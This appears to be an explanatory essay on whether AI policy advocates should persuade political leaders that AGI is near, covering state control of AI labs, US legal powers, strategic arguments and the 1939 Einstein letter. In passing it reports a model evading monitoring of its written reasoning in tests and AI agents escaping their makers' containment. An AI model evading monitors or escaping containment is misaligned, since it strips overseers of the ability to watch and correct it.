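# Should AI policy advocates convince political leaders that AGI is coming? Persuasion, state control and the risks of calling for nationalisation

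## What officials might be convinced of, and what nationalisation means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. Companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind are trying to build it. Policy advocates, the people and organisations outside government who try to change what officials believe or do about AI, disagree about what to tell political leaders. Some want to persuade leaders that AGI is only a few years away, because they think governments will otherwise prepare too late. Others fear that a government that believes this will rush to build AGI before its rivals, seize the companies developing it, or misuse the result.

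An advocate who has half an hour with a minister has time to make one point properly, perhaps two. She could argue that AGI will arrive soon, that the first country to control it will dominate the others, or that its builders may be unable to control it at all. The minister can accept any one of these claims without the others, and what he does next depends heavily on which one he accepts.

### Three beliefs

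Belief in imminence is an official's belief that AGI will arrive within a few years. This belief alone is a reason to prepare for AGI, but not to build it or to stop others from building it. For example, an employment minister who expects AGI in 2029 might bring forward a reform of unemployment insurance that she had planned for the 2030s.

Belief in strategic value means believing that whoever controls AGI first gains a decisive military or economic advantage. A defence minister who believes this has reason to fund a national programme and keep advanced chips from rivals, and he will tend to see delays for safety tests as letting rivals get ahead. He need not think AGI is close, and might want to start early even if he expected it in 2045.

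Officials who believe in loss of control think advanced AI may escape the control of whoever builds it, including their own side. A science minister with this belief might require developers to pass safety tests before they train a larger model. She would want the rule to apply to her own country's laboratories as much as to foreign ones, because a lead over rivals does not make a system easier to control.

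An official who believes that AGI is imminent and strategically valuable, but has not considered loss of control, has reason to fear that a rival will build it first and no reason for caution. That fear drives a race, in which each side cuts caution to avoid arriving second. Herd (2025), in *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, argues that alerting a government to the power of AGI is a separate project from alerting it to the danger of AGI that does not do what its makers intend. He doubts that governments will act on the danger out of moral duty. He expects them to act once they see AGI as a route to power, as they did with nuclear weapons, and he expects national-security officials to see it before politicians do. Herd offers this as conjecture and says that he has no expertise in government or law. If he is right, officials will accept the power of AGI more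 readily than its danger, and an advocate who spends a half-hour meeting on loss of control may find that the minister remembers mainly the part about power.

Companies can blur these beliefs too. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay from mid-2026, criticises Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for conflating the claim that advanced AI needs strong safety governance with the claim that the United States should keep a decisive lead over China. Making the technology sound more catastrophic strengthens the case for American controls on China and gives Beijing more reason to treat American laboratories as part of a military effort.

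### Capabilities and forecasts in late 2026

Advocates disagree about whether AGI is near and whether to press the claim, and loose vocabulary makes that disagreement worse. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. But on 29 September 2026, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced, President Trump signed an order requiring federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official documents. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), explains that for now the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition, which only Congress could enact. An American official who talks about super intelligence may therefore be following a style rule rather than expressing a belief that AGI is coming.

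Current systems can do some things that very few people can. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model, given the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, this is the first model the company has released to outside users that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and in some tests it evades monitoring of its written reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra did. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had prepared with Claude.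 Inc. Russia reports that the proof passed independent technical checks within a week, although the Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet recognised it. Forecasts of AGI nevertheless differ by more than twenty years. Inc. Russia also reports that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 percent. His colleague Demis Hassabis now expects it in two to three years (Hunt, *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*, 2026). The median forecast of LEAP, an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is 2050.

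Part of the gap comes from definitions. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares several forecasts and finds that LEAP's experts had a demanding test in mind, in which AI beats a top-tenth expert on 90 percent of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. The investor Nathan Benaich closed his *State of AI Report* in October 2026 with the prediction "AGI 2027" but did not define AGI, and Lee complains that nobody will know how to score the prediction. Researchers disagree even when they share a definition. In a small online survey that month, Cybernews asked 103 of them about AGI, which it described as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3 percent answered that AGI already exists, 24.3 percent expected it within two years,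 and 52.4 percent thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Legg, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman all work for companies that are trying to build AGI. Altman predicted on 1 December that progress would accelerate again in 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026).

Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon reach officials anyway. In November, *Defense One*, which covers the US military, published Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) with a headline about experts warning that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. An advocate who tells a minister to expect "AGI by 2028" can cite serious people who agree with her, but she cannot claim a consensus, and she ought to explain what she means by AGI.

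### The range of state control

Nationalisation means the state takes ownership or operating control of AI companies or their development work. Soft nationalisation means the state gains control through contracts, orders, export rules, equity stakes or oversight, but leaves the companies in private hands. Because a government can control a model without owning it, the Cairo Review suggests asking who has custody of a model, who may use it and who decides on its release. The table is ordered roughly from weak control to strong.

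| Form of control | Who owns | Who decides | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal monitoring | The company | The company | The company, at the risk of annoying officials |
| Required testing | The company | The company, unless the law lets officials block a release | Nobody, short of a court challenge |
| Procurement terms | The company | The state for its own use, the company for other customers | The company, by giving up the contract |
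| Export orders | The company | The state, on foreign access | The company only by going to court; it can also ask for a licence |
| Compulsory production orders | The company | The state, on priority and perhaps on terms | The company, on narrow legal grounds |
| Equity stakes | The state and private investors | Whoever holds the votes | The company and its investors, if the sale is voluntary |
| Full ownership | The state | Managers whom the state appoints | Staff, by resigning; former owners can sue |
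| State AGI project | The state owns the programme | The officials who run it | The legislature, by withholding money; researchers, by staying away |

The order is only approximate. A government that holds 5 percent of a company in non-voting shares may have less say over the company's models than one that is a large customer.

Informal monitoring needs no new law. Herd imagines two officials who visit each leading laboratory and ask to follow its progress. They say the request is unofficial and that nobody wants the fuss of involving Congress or the president. He thinks a company would be foolish to send them away, because they could always mention the laws on military technology. Voters and judges would also have little to object to, because no one would have issued an order. Something similar may already exist, as the Cairo Review relays reports that several AI executives believe officials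 now expect early access to advanced models and continuous consultation around major launches.

Government testing of AI models in the United States is formally voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, evaluates models from companies that agree to take part. A presidential order of June 2026 rejected licensing and created a voluntary 30-day process for companies to give the government access to a model before release. It is less clear what happens when the government and a company disagree. After the government had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to a model called Fable 5 in 2026, the Cairo Review concluded that nobody had settled who has the authority to release, delay or modify a model.

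### The American legal tools

A government can set terms as a customer. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days, according to law professor Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). A company that dislikes such terms can normally refuse them and lose only the contract.

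A company that walks away loses more if the government then designates it a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon did this to an American company for the first time in March 2026, when it designated Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) sets out the two laws involved. Under the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, the secretary can exclude a supplier from contracts for national-security systems to reduce the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert them. He must first find in writing that the step is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and he must notify Congress. Just Security, a law and policy site, stresses that this power is narrow, covering some of the military's most sensitive information systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons. Contractors may still use the supplier's products in their other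 business. The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, requires more procedure. According to a guide for contractors on Mondaq, an interagency council must approve the designation, and the company has 30 days to respond and can challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

Export controls let the government require a licence before a company supplies certain goods, software or technology to foreigners. They cover "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, and the Biden administration began using them in 2022 to limit China's access to advanced chips. Herd thinks the same rules could cover AGI if officials took its potential seriously. His list of applicable laws came from a chatbot, so it is better evidence of what people in the field were contemplating in March 2025 than of what a court would uphold. An export order could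 also affect domestic users, because a company that cannot easily separate them from foreign users may have to withdraw an online model from everyone.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president broad authority to direct private industry for national defence. Rozenshtein distinguishes several powers within it. The best established, under Title I, lets the government require a company to fill its order before anyone else's. Title I also lets the president compel companies to accept contracts and allocate their goods and services on conditions he thinks necessary, but presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. Title VII lets the government gather information from companies. President Biden used it to make AI developers report on their training runs and safety tests, under an order that the government has since rescinded.

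How much a company can refuse under Title I depends on what the government asks for. By default, a company may reject an order for something it does not supply, but the Commerce Department can override that default, and defiance carries criminal penalties. If the government demanded a model without the developer's usage restrictions, officials would argue that they want the same product on different terms, and the company would answer that it sells no such product. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government here. He thinks officials would have a harder case if they demanded that the company retrain the model, since a retrained model looks much more like a new product. He adds that the government may not need to win in court, because a credible threat can change a company's behaviour. Business Today (2026) notes that the government has to pay for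 what it orders and that the Act does not typically permit it to seize a company. The government can also use the Act to offer loans and purchase commitments, which CBS News describes in *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*, along with an October 2026 plan to spend $150 million under the Act on fuel production.

### Ownership and a state project

Equity stakes make the state a part-owner of a company, but don't always give it power over the company. The US government already holds a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, counts such stakes as one way nationalisation has already begun. He would keep any public holding in AI companies passive, with capped or suspended votes and no power to direct what models produce. A stake with voting control and board seats would give the state power over the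 company, and at some point the state would effectively own it.

Full ownership faces practical obstacles. The Cairo Review lists unresolved questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional law, and adds that the leading laboratories depend on cloud contracts, chip supplies and energy deals that a government would also have to sort out. It predicts that the United States will settle for an arrangement like its defence industry, with private owners, classified work and government priority in a crisis. It argues that Beijing has even less need to seize companies formally, because it can already steer them through party channels, model registration, procurement and the allocation of computing power. These are reasons to expect restraint from a moderately worried government, but Herd suspects that a government that believes it is in a crisis does what it wants. If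 so, the more thoroughly a government has been convinced, the less these obstacles matter.

A state AGI project is a programme that a government funds and directs to build AGI. People often compare it to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. The project might absorb existing companies, hire them as contractors or compete with them, so a government could start one without nationalising any company. People most fear concentration of power from such a project, meaning that a small group gains control that elections, courts or rivals can no longer check. A company can refuse a contract it objects to, and the public may hear why, but an official inside a secret programme has fewer ways to object.

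Ministers could favour state control for opposite reasons. A minister who fears loss of control might take over the laboratories to slow their work down, but a successor who cares only about strategic value would inherit the same powers and could use them to speed it up. Herd's case for state control is that fewer separate projects would mean fewer chances of reckless or malicious use, and that governments are typically more patient than corporations. The drawback he gives is a possible race between states that distrust each other.

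## The arguments for and against persuading officials

In early 2025 the White House asked the public what should go into its plan for AI, and more than 8,000 people and organisations replied, according to Brakel's *The White House AI Action Plan* (2025). Respondents who thought AGI was close had to decide whether to say so. Herd first planned to recommend a study committee and perhaps leave out the risk that AI kills everyone, but after finishing his analysis of government control he decided to give his full opinion. He had concluded that officials would notice the military importance of AGI anyway, and that if they noticed early enough they might work with China to limit its spread.

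### Time to prepare

The simplest reason to tell officials about AGI is that governments need years to staff an agency, pass a law or negotiate a treaty. If AGI may arrive within a few years, a government that waits until the danger is obvious will start too late, so advocates should convince it now. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that some problems will arrive before superintelligence can help with them, and that work on some solutions has to begin well in advance. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) quotes them in order to criticise them. After AI agents escaped their makers' containment, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, an institute that advises governments on AI law, called for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate, and a government able to respond, all in place before the next major incident.

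Anton Leicht, a writer who used to work in German politics and lobbying, argues in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* (2025) that advocates who urge specific rules for superintelligence now will probably get the wrong rules or none. He thinks the right rules depend on technical details that nobody knows yet, such as how AI will get from human level to far beyond it and which dangers will appear on the way. Those details will become clear only once companies have built human-level AI and people are using it widely, and politicians won't consider measures on the necessary scale until then. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), he argues that if campaigners had built a movement around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a legal threshold of 10^25 calculations for training a model, they would have been defending an unworkable demand by 2025.

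The force of this objection depends on how quickly AI moves from human level to superintelligence. Leicht expects this to take years and says his argument does not suit people who expect a rapid intelligence explosion. If they are right, the period in which he wants governments to make the big decisions will be extremely short.

Leicht's plan has a further difficulty, which he recognises. He expects widespread AGI to cost many white-collar workers their jobs, tempt frightened states to attack before a rival pulls ahead, and overwhelm legislatures that already struggle with social media. Policymakers would therefore be least able to act just when they finally knew enough. He recommends working now on the labour market, on wide access to advanced AI, and on officials' ability to follow its progress. But a minister has little reason to spend money on any of this unless she thinks AGI may be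 coming. Leicht has a good case against handing her a draft treaty on superintelligence, but his case against telling her that AGI may be near is much weaker.

Dean Ball, the lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, offers a way to act under this uncertainty. In a September 2025 interview with Wiblin, he took the possibility of superintelligence seriously but preferred measures that a government would be unlikely to regret if his expectations proved wrong. Gathering signatures for a call to action does not by itself identify such measures. *A Call For Action on AI Raises More Questions* describes a statement by economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, which warned that AI might become radically more powerful within ten years. The essay argues that good intentions will not stop a call for an AI policy response from going wrong.

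### Would belief in AGI start a race?

Herd and others also argued about the White House consultation in the comments on a March 2025 post by Dave Kasten, a commentator on AI policy. One contributor thought convincing governments about AGI was less risky than leaving them on their present course. The contributor argued that governments already believed in AI, if not in AGI, and were already doing most of what someone who wanted to speed up AGI would ask of them, so believing in AGI could not make their actions much worse.

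The plan the consultation produced in July 2025 supports the premise. According to Zvi's *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good* (2025), its three pillars were to accelerate AI innovation, build American AI infrastructure, and lead in international AI diplomacy and security. Under the plan, officials were to find and remove regulations that hindered AI, and to consider a state's regulatory climate when awarding federal money for AI.

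Still, a government can be enthusiastic about AI without putting all the leading researchers into one secret programme or threatening to bomb a foreign data centre. Leicht's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* (2025) discusses a strategy by the safety advocate Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, in which great powers threaten sabotage to deter each other from building destabilising superintelligence. Only a government that believed in the strategic value of superintelligence would take that kind of risk. Belief in AGI could therefore lead even a government that already favours AI to do a good deal more harm.

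Opponents of persuasion fear that officials will respond by trying to build AGI before other countries do. An official who hears that AI could break into almost any computer network also learns that his own country could have such a weapon, and security officials have a professional duty to think about weapons. The forum post *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* (2023) guesses that the intelligence community will hear points about capability ten times louder than points about danger. The number is rhetorical, but the post gives a small example, an advocacy group's page claiming that criminals would probably use AI to hack everything and shut down the internet. The writer thought that a cybersecurity expert would dismiss the story and that other readers might respond by investing in AI for cyberattacks. The group made some changes after the writer contacted it.

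*Against Aschenbrenner* (2024) gives a historical version of this worry, drawing on Nathan Sears's study of how states responded to threats to all of humanity in the twentieth century. Sears argued that states failed to remove those threats because leaders came to see them as matters of national defence, which called for military strength and deterrence, rather than as a common danger. The AI Now Institute's *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) similarly says that officials and companies now use talk of an arms race and of existential risk (human extinction or something comparably final) to justify fielding military AI faster than older safety standards would allow.

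Leicht adds that advocates can bring about a takeover of AI policy by national security agencies by predicting one. The leading AI companies gain if close ties to the government keep new competitors out, and defence firms gain contracts. Safety advocates hope that a Republican administration that dislikes regulating commercial products will regulate AI if it is seen as a military technology. Once these groups all say that the agencies will soon run AI policy, everybody else rewrites their proposals to fit, and nobody debates whether the agencies *should* run it.

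Herd points out, however, that governments with a strong motive to race can also have a motive to cooperate. The United States and the Soviet Union competed in nuclear weapons, yet both supported the Non-Proliferation Treaty because neither wanted more nuclear states. He imagines a similar arrangement in which the United States and China share the wealth from AGI with countries that agree not to build it, and use surveillance and sabotage against those that refuse. This would have to start early, and it would be harder if AGI needed little computing power. Herd adds in *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* (2026) that Xi Jinping's speech at the 2026 World AI Conference called for measures to "forestall loss of control".

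The nuclear precedent suggests that two governments convinced of the value of AGI might stop a third from building it, but it gives less reason to think that they would stop themselves. The superpowers agreed to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons after both had built large arsenals, and their agreement did not prevent the original race. To hold back from building AGI, the two governments would probably also have to believe that they could lose control of it.

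### Fewer developers, and who they would be

Herd argues for persuasion on the grounds that fewer AGI projects mean fewer chances of accident and misuse. An owner with an unusual religious or political vision might even order a surprise attack, because AGI might let him develop weapons in secret. Governments can reduce the number of developers if they act before the technology has spread too widely, so it may be worth convincing them.

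An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that every AGI project carries a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, independently of the others. Ten projects together carry a risk of about 40 percent, and two projects slightly less than 10 percent. But if the two remaining projects belong to rival governments, and rushing raises the risk of each to 23 percent, the combined risk is back above 40 percent. Herd accepts that government control would probably worsen the race, and he does not claim to know which effect is larger.

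He treats alerting governments to AGI's power and to its danger as separate projects, which matters because his argument requires officials to believe in the power but not necessarily in the danger. A government could restrict AGI to its own laboratory out of self-interest, and so remove many chances of accident and misuse, without accepting that its own system might escape its control. That would give the advocate what she wants outside the laboratory, but if she wants the people inside it to be careful too, she also has to convince the government of the danger.

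Even a well-behaved AGI would strengthen the owner it obeys, and government control would leave fewer owners. If one of them decided to keep power for good, perhaps nobody outside would be strong enough to remove him. An advocate who does not trust current officials or their successors therefore has reason not to alert them to what AGI could do. Herd, who takes this argument seriously, has written that neither the present American nor the present Chinese government seems well suited to controlling the future. He also quotes Kasten's remark that American national-security officials come in at least two kinds: cautious people who have managed nuclear deterrence for decades, and people who would do something like Iran-Contra, the 1980s scandal in which officials secretly sold arms to Iran and sent money to Nicaraguan rebels.

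Leicht objects to "securitisation", by which he means moving decisions about AI from civilian and commercial hands to the security agencies. His objections explain why bad state control could last. Officials can dismiss outside experts by saying they haven't seen the secret evidence, and can keep a decision from voters by classifying it. Once the information is secret and contractors have built their businesses around the arrangement, it is hard to undo.

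Keeping officials ignorant would not be safe either, if *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) is right. Its argument uses the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that freedom survives only where the state is neither too strong nor too weak. AGI could make the state too strong by giving it far better means of surveillance and control. It could also make the state too weak, because private groups with AGI could become so capable that the state loses its authority.

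Officials may recognise what AI can do even if advocates say nothing. In his 2026 article, Herd calls it wishful thinking to hope that the government won't notice, and says the fear of concentrated power is all the more reason to elect a trustworthy administration. He wants people to find or persuade candidates before the 2028 primaries. One commenter replied that polls did not show AI among voters' main concerns, and that successful politicians have learned to ignore the many groups who think their own issue matters most.

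Leicht has moved towards Herd's view of what governments will do. In March 2025 he told advocates to stop treating a security takeover as inevitable. By August 2026, in *Locked Down*, he expected one, and he attributed it mainly to alarming incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, for example, became involved because small banks were worried about cybersecurity. Leicht now wants to distribute power more widely by keeping civilian agencies involved, getting Congress to pass a law soon, and helping independent evaluators become better than the National Security Agency at testing models. Advocates who follow this advice still have to talk to officials about advanced AI, but much of that discussion would be about who should limit the officials' power.

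### What advocates owe officials

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture think that advocates have no right to keep quiet about what they believe. Their 2023 essay addressed people who privately thought that all progress towards AGI should stop, and who put the chance that everyone would otherwise die above 10 percent. Leahy and Alfour said that many of these people publicly supported milder policies to look reasonable, which gave politicians a false idea of what the experts believed. They argued that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, so the experts were lying about something very serious and ought to stop.

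The essay also claims that concealment doesn't work. When Leahy and Alfour called for a halt, people told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed. The two blamed this on the community's louder support for "responsible scaling policies", under which a company keeps building more capable models and promises to add safeguards along the way. Each person who stayed quiet made those who spoke up look more extreme.

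Readers objected to the word "lying". One compared the advocates with somebody who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it can pass, and argued that this is not dishonest unless she also misrepresents what she would prefer. Another suggested that many researchers did not believe in a halt and so did not call for one. A third, who worked in animal advocacy, doubted that other social movements would have made progress without compromising.

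These replies weaken the accusation, but there is still a narrower duty to answer truthfully when an official asks. Another comment gave an example from a US Senate hearing in May 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then turned to jobs. Altman's answer was about jobs. After the scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said he feared that the industry would cause significant harm to the world. The commenter called this a lie of omission. Whether or not that is fair, a senator who relied on the answer would have missed Altman's most important belief, the one about the threat to humanity's existence.

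Candour also requires advocates to disclose reasons for doubt. An advocate who expects AGI in 2028 should tell the minister so, and should also tell him that an expert panel's median forecast is 2050. Leahy and Alfour's argument does not allow her to overstate her case on the grounds that the stakes are high. Nor does it settle whether she should seek a meeting at all, since she can avoid misleading a minister by never speaking to him.

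*AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* argues that regulation can make a catastrophe harder to prevent if advocates win it without explaining why they want it. Suppose they persuade a government to act on AI that helps to make biological weapons, or on jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The companies spend heavily, solve both problems, and legally keep training more capable systems until one escapes control. To tighten the rules, the advocates must go back to officials who think the matter is closed and explain a much larger danger that they had kept to themselves. Some officials will feel deceived. The post concludes that it would be better to explain the actual problem from the start.

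In the comments, the post's writer insisted that delaying AI by a couple of months would not solve the technical problem of making it safe. One reader supposed an 80 percent chance that AI will advance slowly enough for ordinary regulation to help, and a 50 percent chance that regulation then works, so that it succeeds in 40 percent of all cases. The reader considered this far better than a strategy that works 5 percent of the time however fast AI advances, even though only that strategy offers any hope if AI advances quickly. The writer later reported a change of mind and said the post no longer fully represented their views.

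Campaigners still disagree about whether concern over AI's present harms can lead to concern over extinction. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First, quoted in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), thinks that people who worry about jobs today can also believe in worse dangers, so present concerns may bring extinction onto the agenda. Leicht is more doubtful, because he thinks that many policies would satisfy voters who want regulation but do little to make AI safer, and that politicians will happily choose those. *The current bottleneck is political will* (2026), whose writer discloses a conflict of interest as head of a think tank that lobbies on AI, reports that recent events had caught policymakers' attention but that they were still worried about the wrong risks. If so, paying attention to AI has not been enough to make officials worry about the larger dangers.

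### Accountability for present systems

AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights, would prefer advocates to talk less about AGI. In its September 2025 position paper, Loi and colleagues argue that officials have limited attention and that AGI takes too much of it. They object that people who say AGI is coming treat a choice as inevitable. In their view, officials then discuss how to prepare for superintelligence instead of which AI systems society wants and who should be allowed to build them.

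They also object to the arithmetic behind some warnings. Multiplying even a 1 percent chance of extinction by a practically infinite number of future people gives a result that outweighs any violation of rights today. But the 1 percent is based on experts' opinions, not on repeated observations like those of coin tosses. According to the paper, this reasoning suits the companies because they can fund research on distant catastrophes and look responsible while avoiding accountability for discrimination, election misinformation or the water their data centres use.

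The paper's evidence concerns money and access. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, has given $336 million to AI safety research. A fellowship it funded placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich became one of the four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy in 2023 and 2024. This shows that people worried about extreme risks gained access to policymakers, but not that a law on discrimination failed because of them, which the claim about displacement requires.

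Whether AGI talk suits companies also depends on what the advocate says. A company may welcome the claim that its product will soon be the most important technology in history, but it has less to gain from a minister who agrees with Leahy and Alfour that it should stop building that product. Advocates do not need to appeal to the interests of trillions of future people, because a catastrophe within the next decade would harm people who are alive now.

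By 2026 the two agendas overlapped more than AlgorithmWatch had expected. LawAI's Arnold said that AI agents escaping containment had gone from a theoretical problem to an urgent one within weeks, and she asked for investigations and mandatory reports, which are ordinary tools of accountability. Ball likewise argues that many measures against catastrophe also help with present harms, such as suicides among teenagers who use AI. But AlgorithmWatch is still right that some messages compete. If an advocate spends ten minutes discussing with a minister when superintelligence might arrive, they can't use that time to discuss a benefits system that wrongly cuts people off.

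### A worked example

Much of the disagreement is about what the government would do if advocates did not try to persuade it. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose a government convinced that AGI is coming acts well with probability *q*, producing a benefit *B*, and otherwise acts badly, producing a harm *H*, both measured relative to a government that stays unconvinced. If the government would never become convinced without the advocate, the expected value of persuading it is *qB* − (1 − *q*)*H*, and she should go ahead only if this is positive.

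Now suppose that events will convince the government anyway, and that it would then act well with probability *c*. Without the advocate, the outcome is worth *cB* − (1 − *c*)*H*. Subtracting this from the value of persuasion leaves (*q* − *c*)(*B* + *H*). Let *B* = 2, *H* = 3, *q* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.3.

| Government | Value without the advocate | Value with the advocate | Gain from persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
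| Would never be convinced | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Events will convince it anyway | −1.5 | −0.5 | +1 |

The advocate's action and the chance that a convinced government behaves badly are the same in both rows. In the first row, she should stay silent unless *q* is above 0.6. In the second, she should speak whenever *q* is higher than *c*, even if both are low, because the government will act on AGI anyway and speaking improves the odds that it acts well.

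She will usually not know which row applies. If events would convince the government with probability *p*, her expected gain with these numbers is 1.5*p* − 0.5, which is positive once *p* exceeds one third. Herd thinks *p* is high, as did Leicht in 2026. The commenter on Kasten's post would dispute the zero in the first row. If the present course of an unconvinced government is already worth −0.75, persuasion gains 0.25 even in that row.

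*c* may not be lower than *q*. Leicht's *Against Wake-Up Calls* (2025) gives reasons to expect that officials will draw poor lessons from events. After an AI-enabled cyberattack, they may learn too late or never that AI was involved, and buy better firewalls. They may respond to a faked video that moves the stock market by passing a law about faked videos. Leicht compares this with France, which responded to German rearmament by strengthening the Maginot Line, a row of fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. Near misses rarely make national headlines, so officials may learn nothing from them.

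But an advocate can also teach a poor lesson. If the minister remembers only that AGI is powerful, *q* might fall to 0.2. Persuasion then loses 0.5 even when events would have convinced the government anyway, because the advocate has left it with a worse understanding than events would have. Nobody has measured *q*. Briefings provide some evidence of what legislators take away from a meeting, but much less of how their government would behave in a crisis.

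The model also leaves out the value of time. A government convinced in 2026 rather than 2029 has three more years to train inspectors and negotiate with rivals, which would raise *B*, but also three more years to build a secret programme, which would raise *H*. Leicht suspects that the first shock does the most to settle politicians' positions. If so, an advocate who reaches them before the shock may achieve much more than one who brings the same message a month after it.

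Officials also believe things to different degrees, whereas the model has a single government that is either convinced or not. In a discussion of *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, one commenter said that "the government" is too large and diffuse to know anything complicated, although some people and teams in it may understand AGI well. A science ministry might be fairly sure that AI could escape control, while the defence ministry was certain that AI would win wars. A half-convinced finance minister might then approve the defence ministry's request for a new computing centre and put off the science ministry's request for inspectors.

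## Two earlier campaigns: the atomic bomb in 1939 and Japanese computing in 1983

Nobody can yet observe how a government behaves once advocates have convinced it that AGI is coming, but two earlier campaigns by experts are over and can be studied. In 1939 physicists warned the American president that Germany might build an atomic bomb. In the early 1980s computer scientists told Congress that Japan was about to take the lead in artificial intelligence. The government spent large sums in response to both warnings, and historians can now check whether the experts were right and what happened to their influence.

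### The letter to Roosevelt

At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms can split. If each splitting atom released particles that split further atoms, the chain reaction could release enormous energy. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, feared that Germany would use the discovery to build a weapon. He had no access to the White House, so in July 1939 he went to see Albert Einstein, whose fame would help him get a hearing there.

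Their letter to President Roosevelt is dated 2 August. In the copy published by the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Einstein calls powerful new bombs conceivable, "though much less certain" than the chain reaction. He thought one bomb, carried by boat into a port, might destroy the whole port and some of the surrounding land, but that such bombs might be too heavy for an aircraft. His evidence about Germany was thin. The Germans had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines they had taken over. German physicists were studying uranium, as the Department of Energy's *August 2, 1939* also notes. He asked for rather little: someone to keep the government in touch with the physicists, a secure supply of ore, and help in finding money for experiments, some of it from private donors.

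Einstein was therefore telling Roosevelt that an atomic bomb could have strategic value, and he was candid about how uncertain the weapon was. He set no conditions on what the government might do with a bomb. Szilard probably wrote most of the text, according to the notes to *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997), although the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* quotes a judgment that Einstein was deeply involved in writing and revising it.

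The letter reached Roosevelt only in mid-October, after war had broken out in Europe. *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, a page in German History in Documents and Images, says that he then ordered his generals to act. In fact, the result was a small advisory committee under Lyman Briggs, the head of the government's standards laboratory, which approved $6,000 for materials. The warning had persuaded Roosevelt to have someone look into it, but not to build anything.

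### British findings and army control

The evidence that changed American policy came from Britain. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only a small quantity of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily. A British government committee, code-named MAUD, checked the idea and concluded in July 1941 that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 could explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, and that Britain could have enough for a first bomb by the end of 1943.

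In August 1941 the physicist Mark Oliphant flew from Britain to the United States to ask why nobody had replied to the British papers. He found that Briggs had put them in his safe without showing them to his committee. Oliphant then lobbied American physicists directly. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's military research, took the British conclusions to Roosevelt on 9 October, before the United States had entered the war. The president told him to find out what building a bomb would require.

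Einstein could offer Roosevelt only the possibility of a bomb, whereas the British gave him estimates of its weight, its explosive force and the date it could be ready. It is therefore doubtful that Einstein's letter was decisive. Without it, the British would still have done their calculations, and Bush would probably still have heard about them. The letter got some experiments started early, but it also left a cautious official in charge of the subject for two years, and he did not press it.

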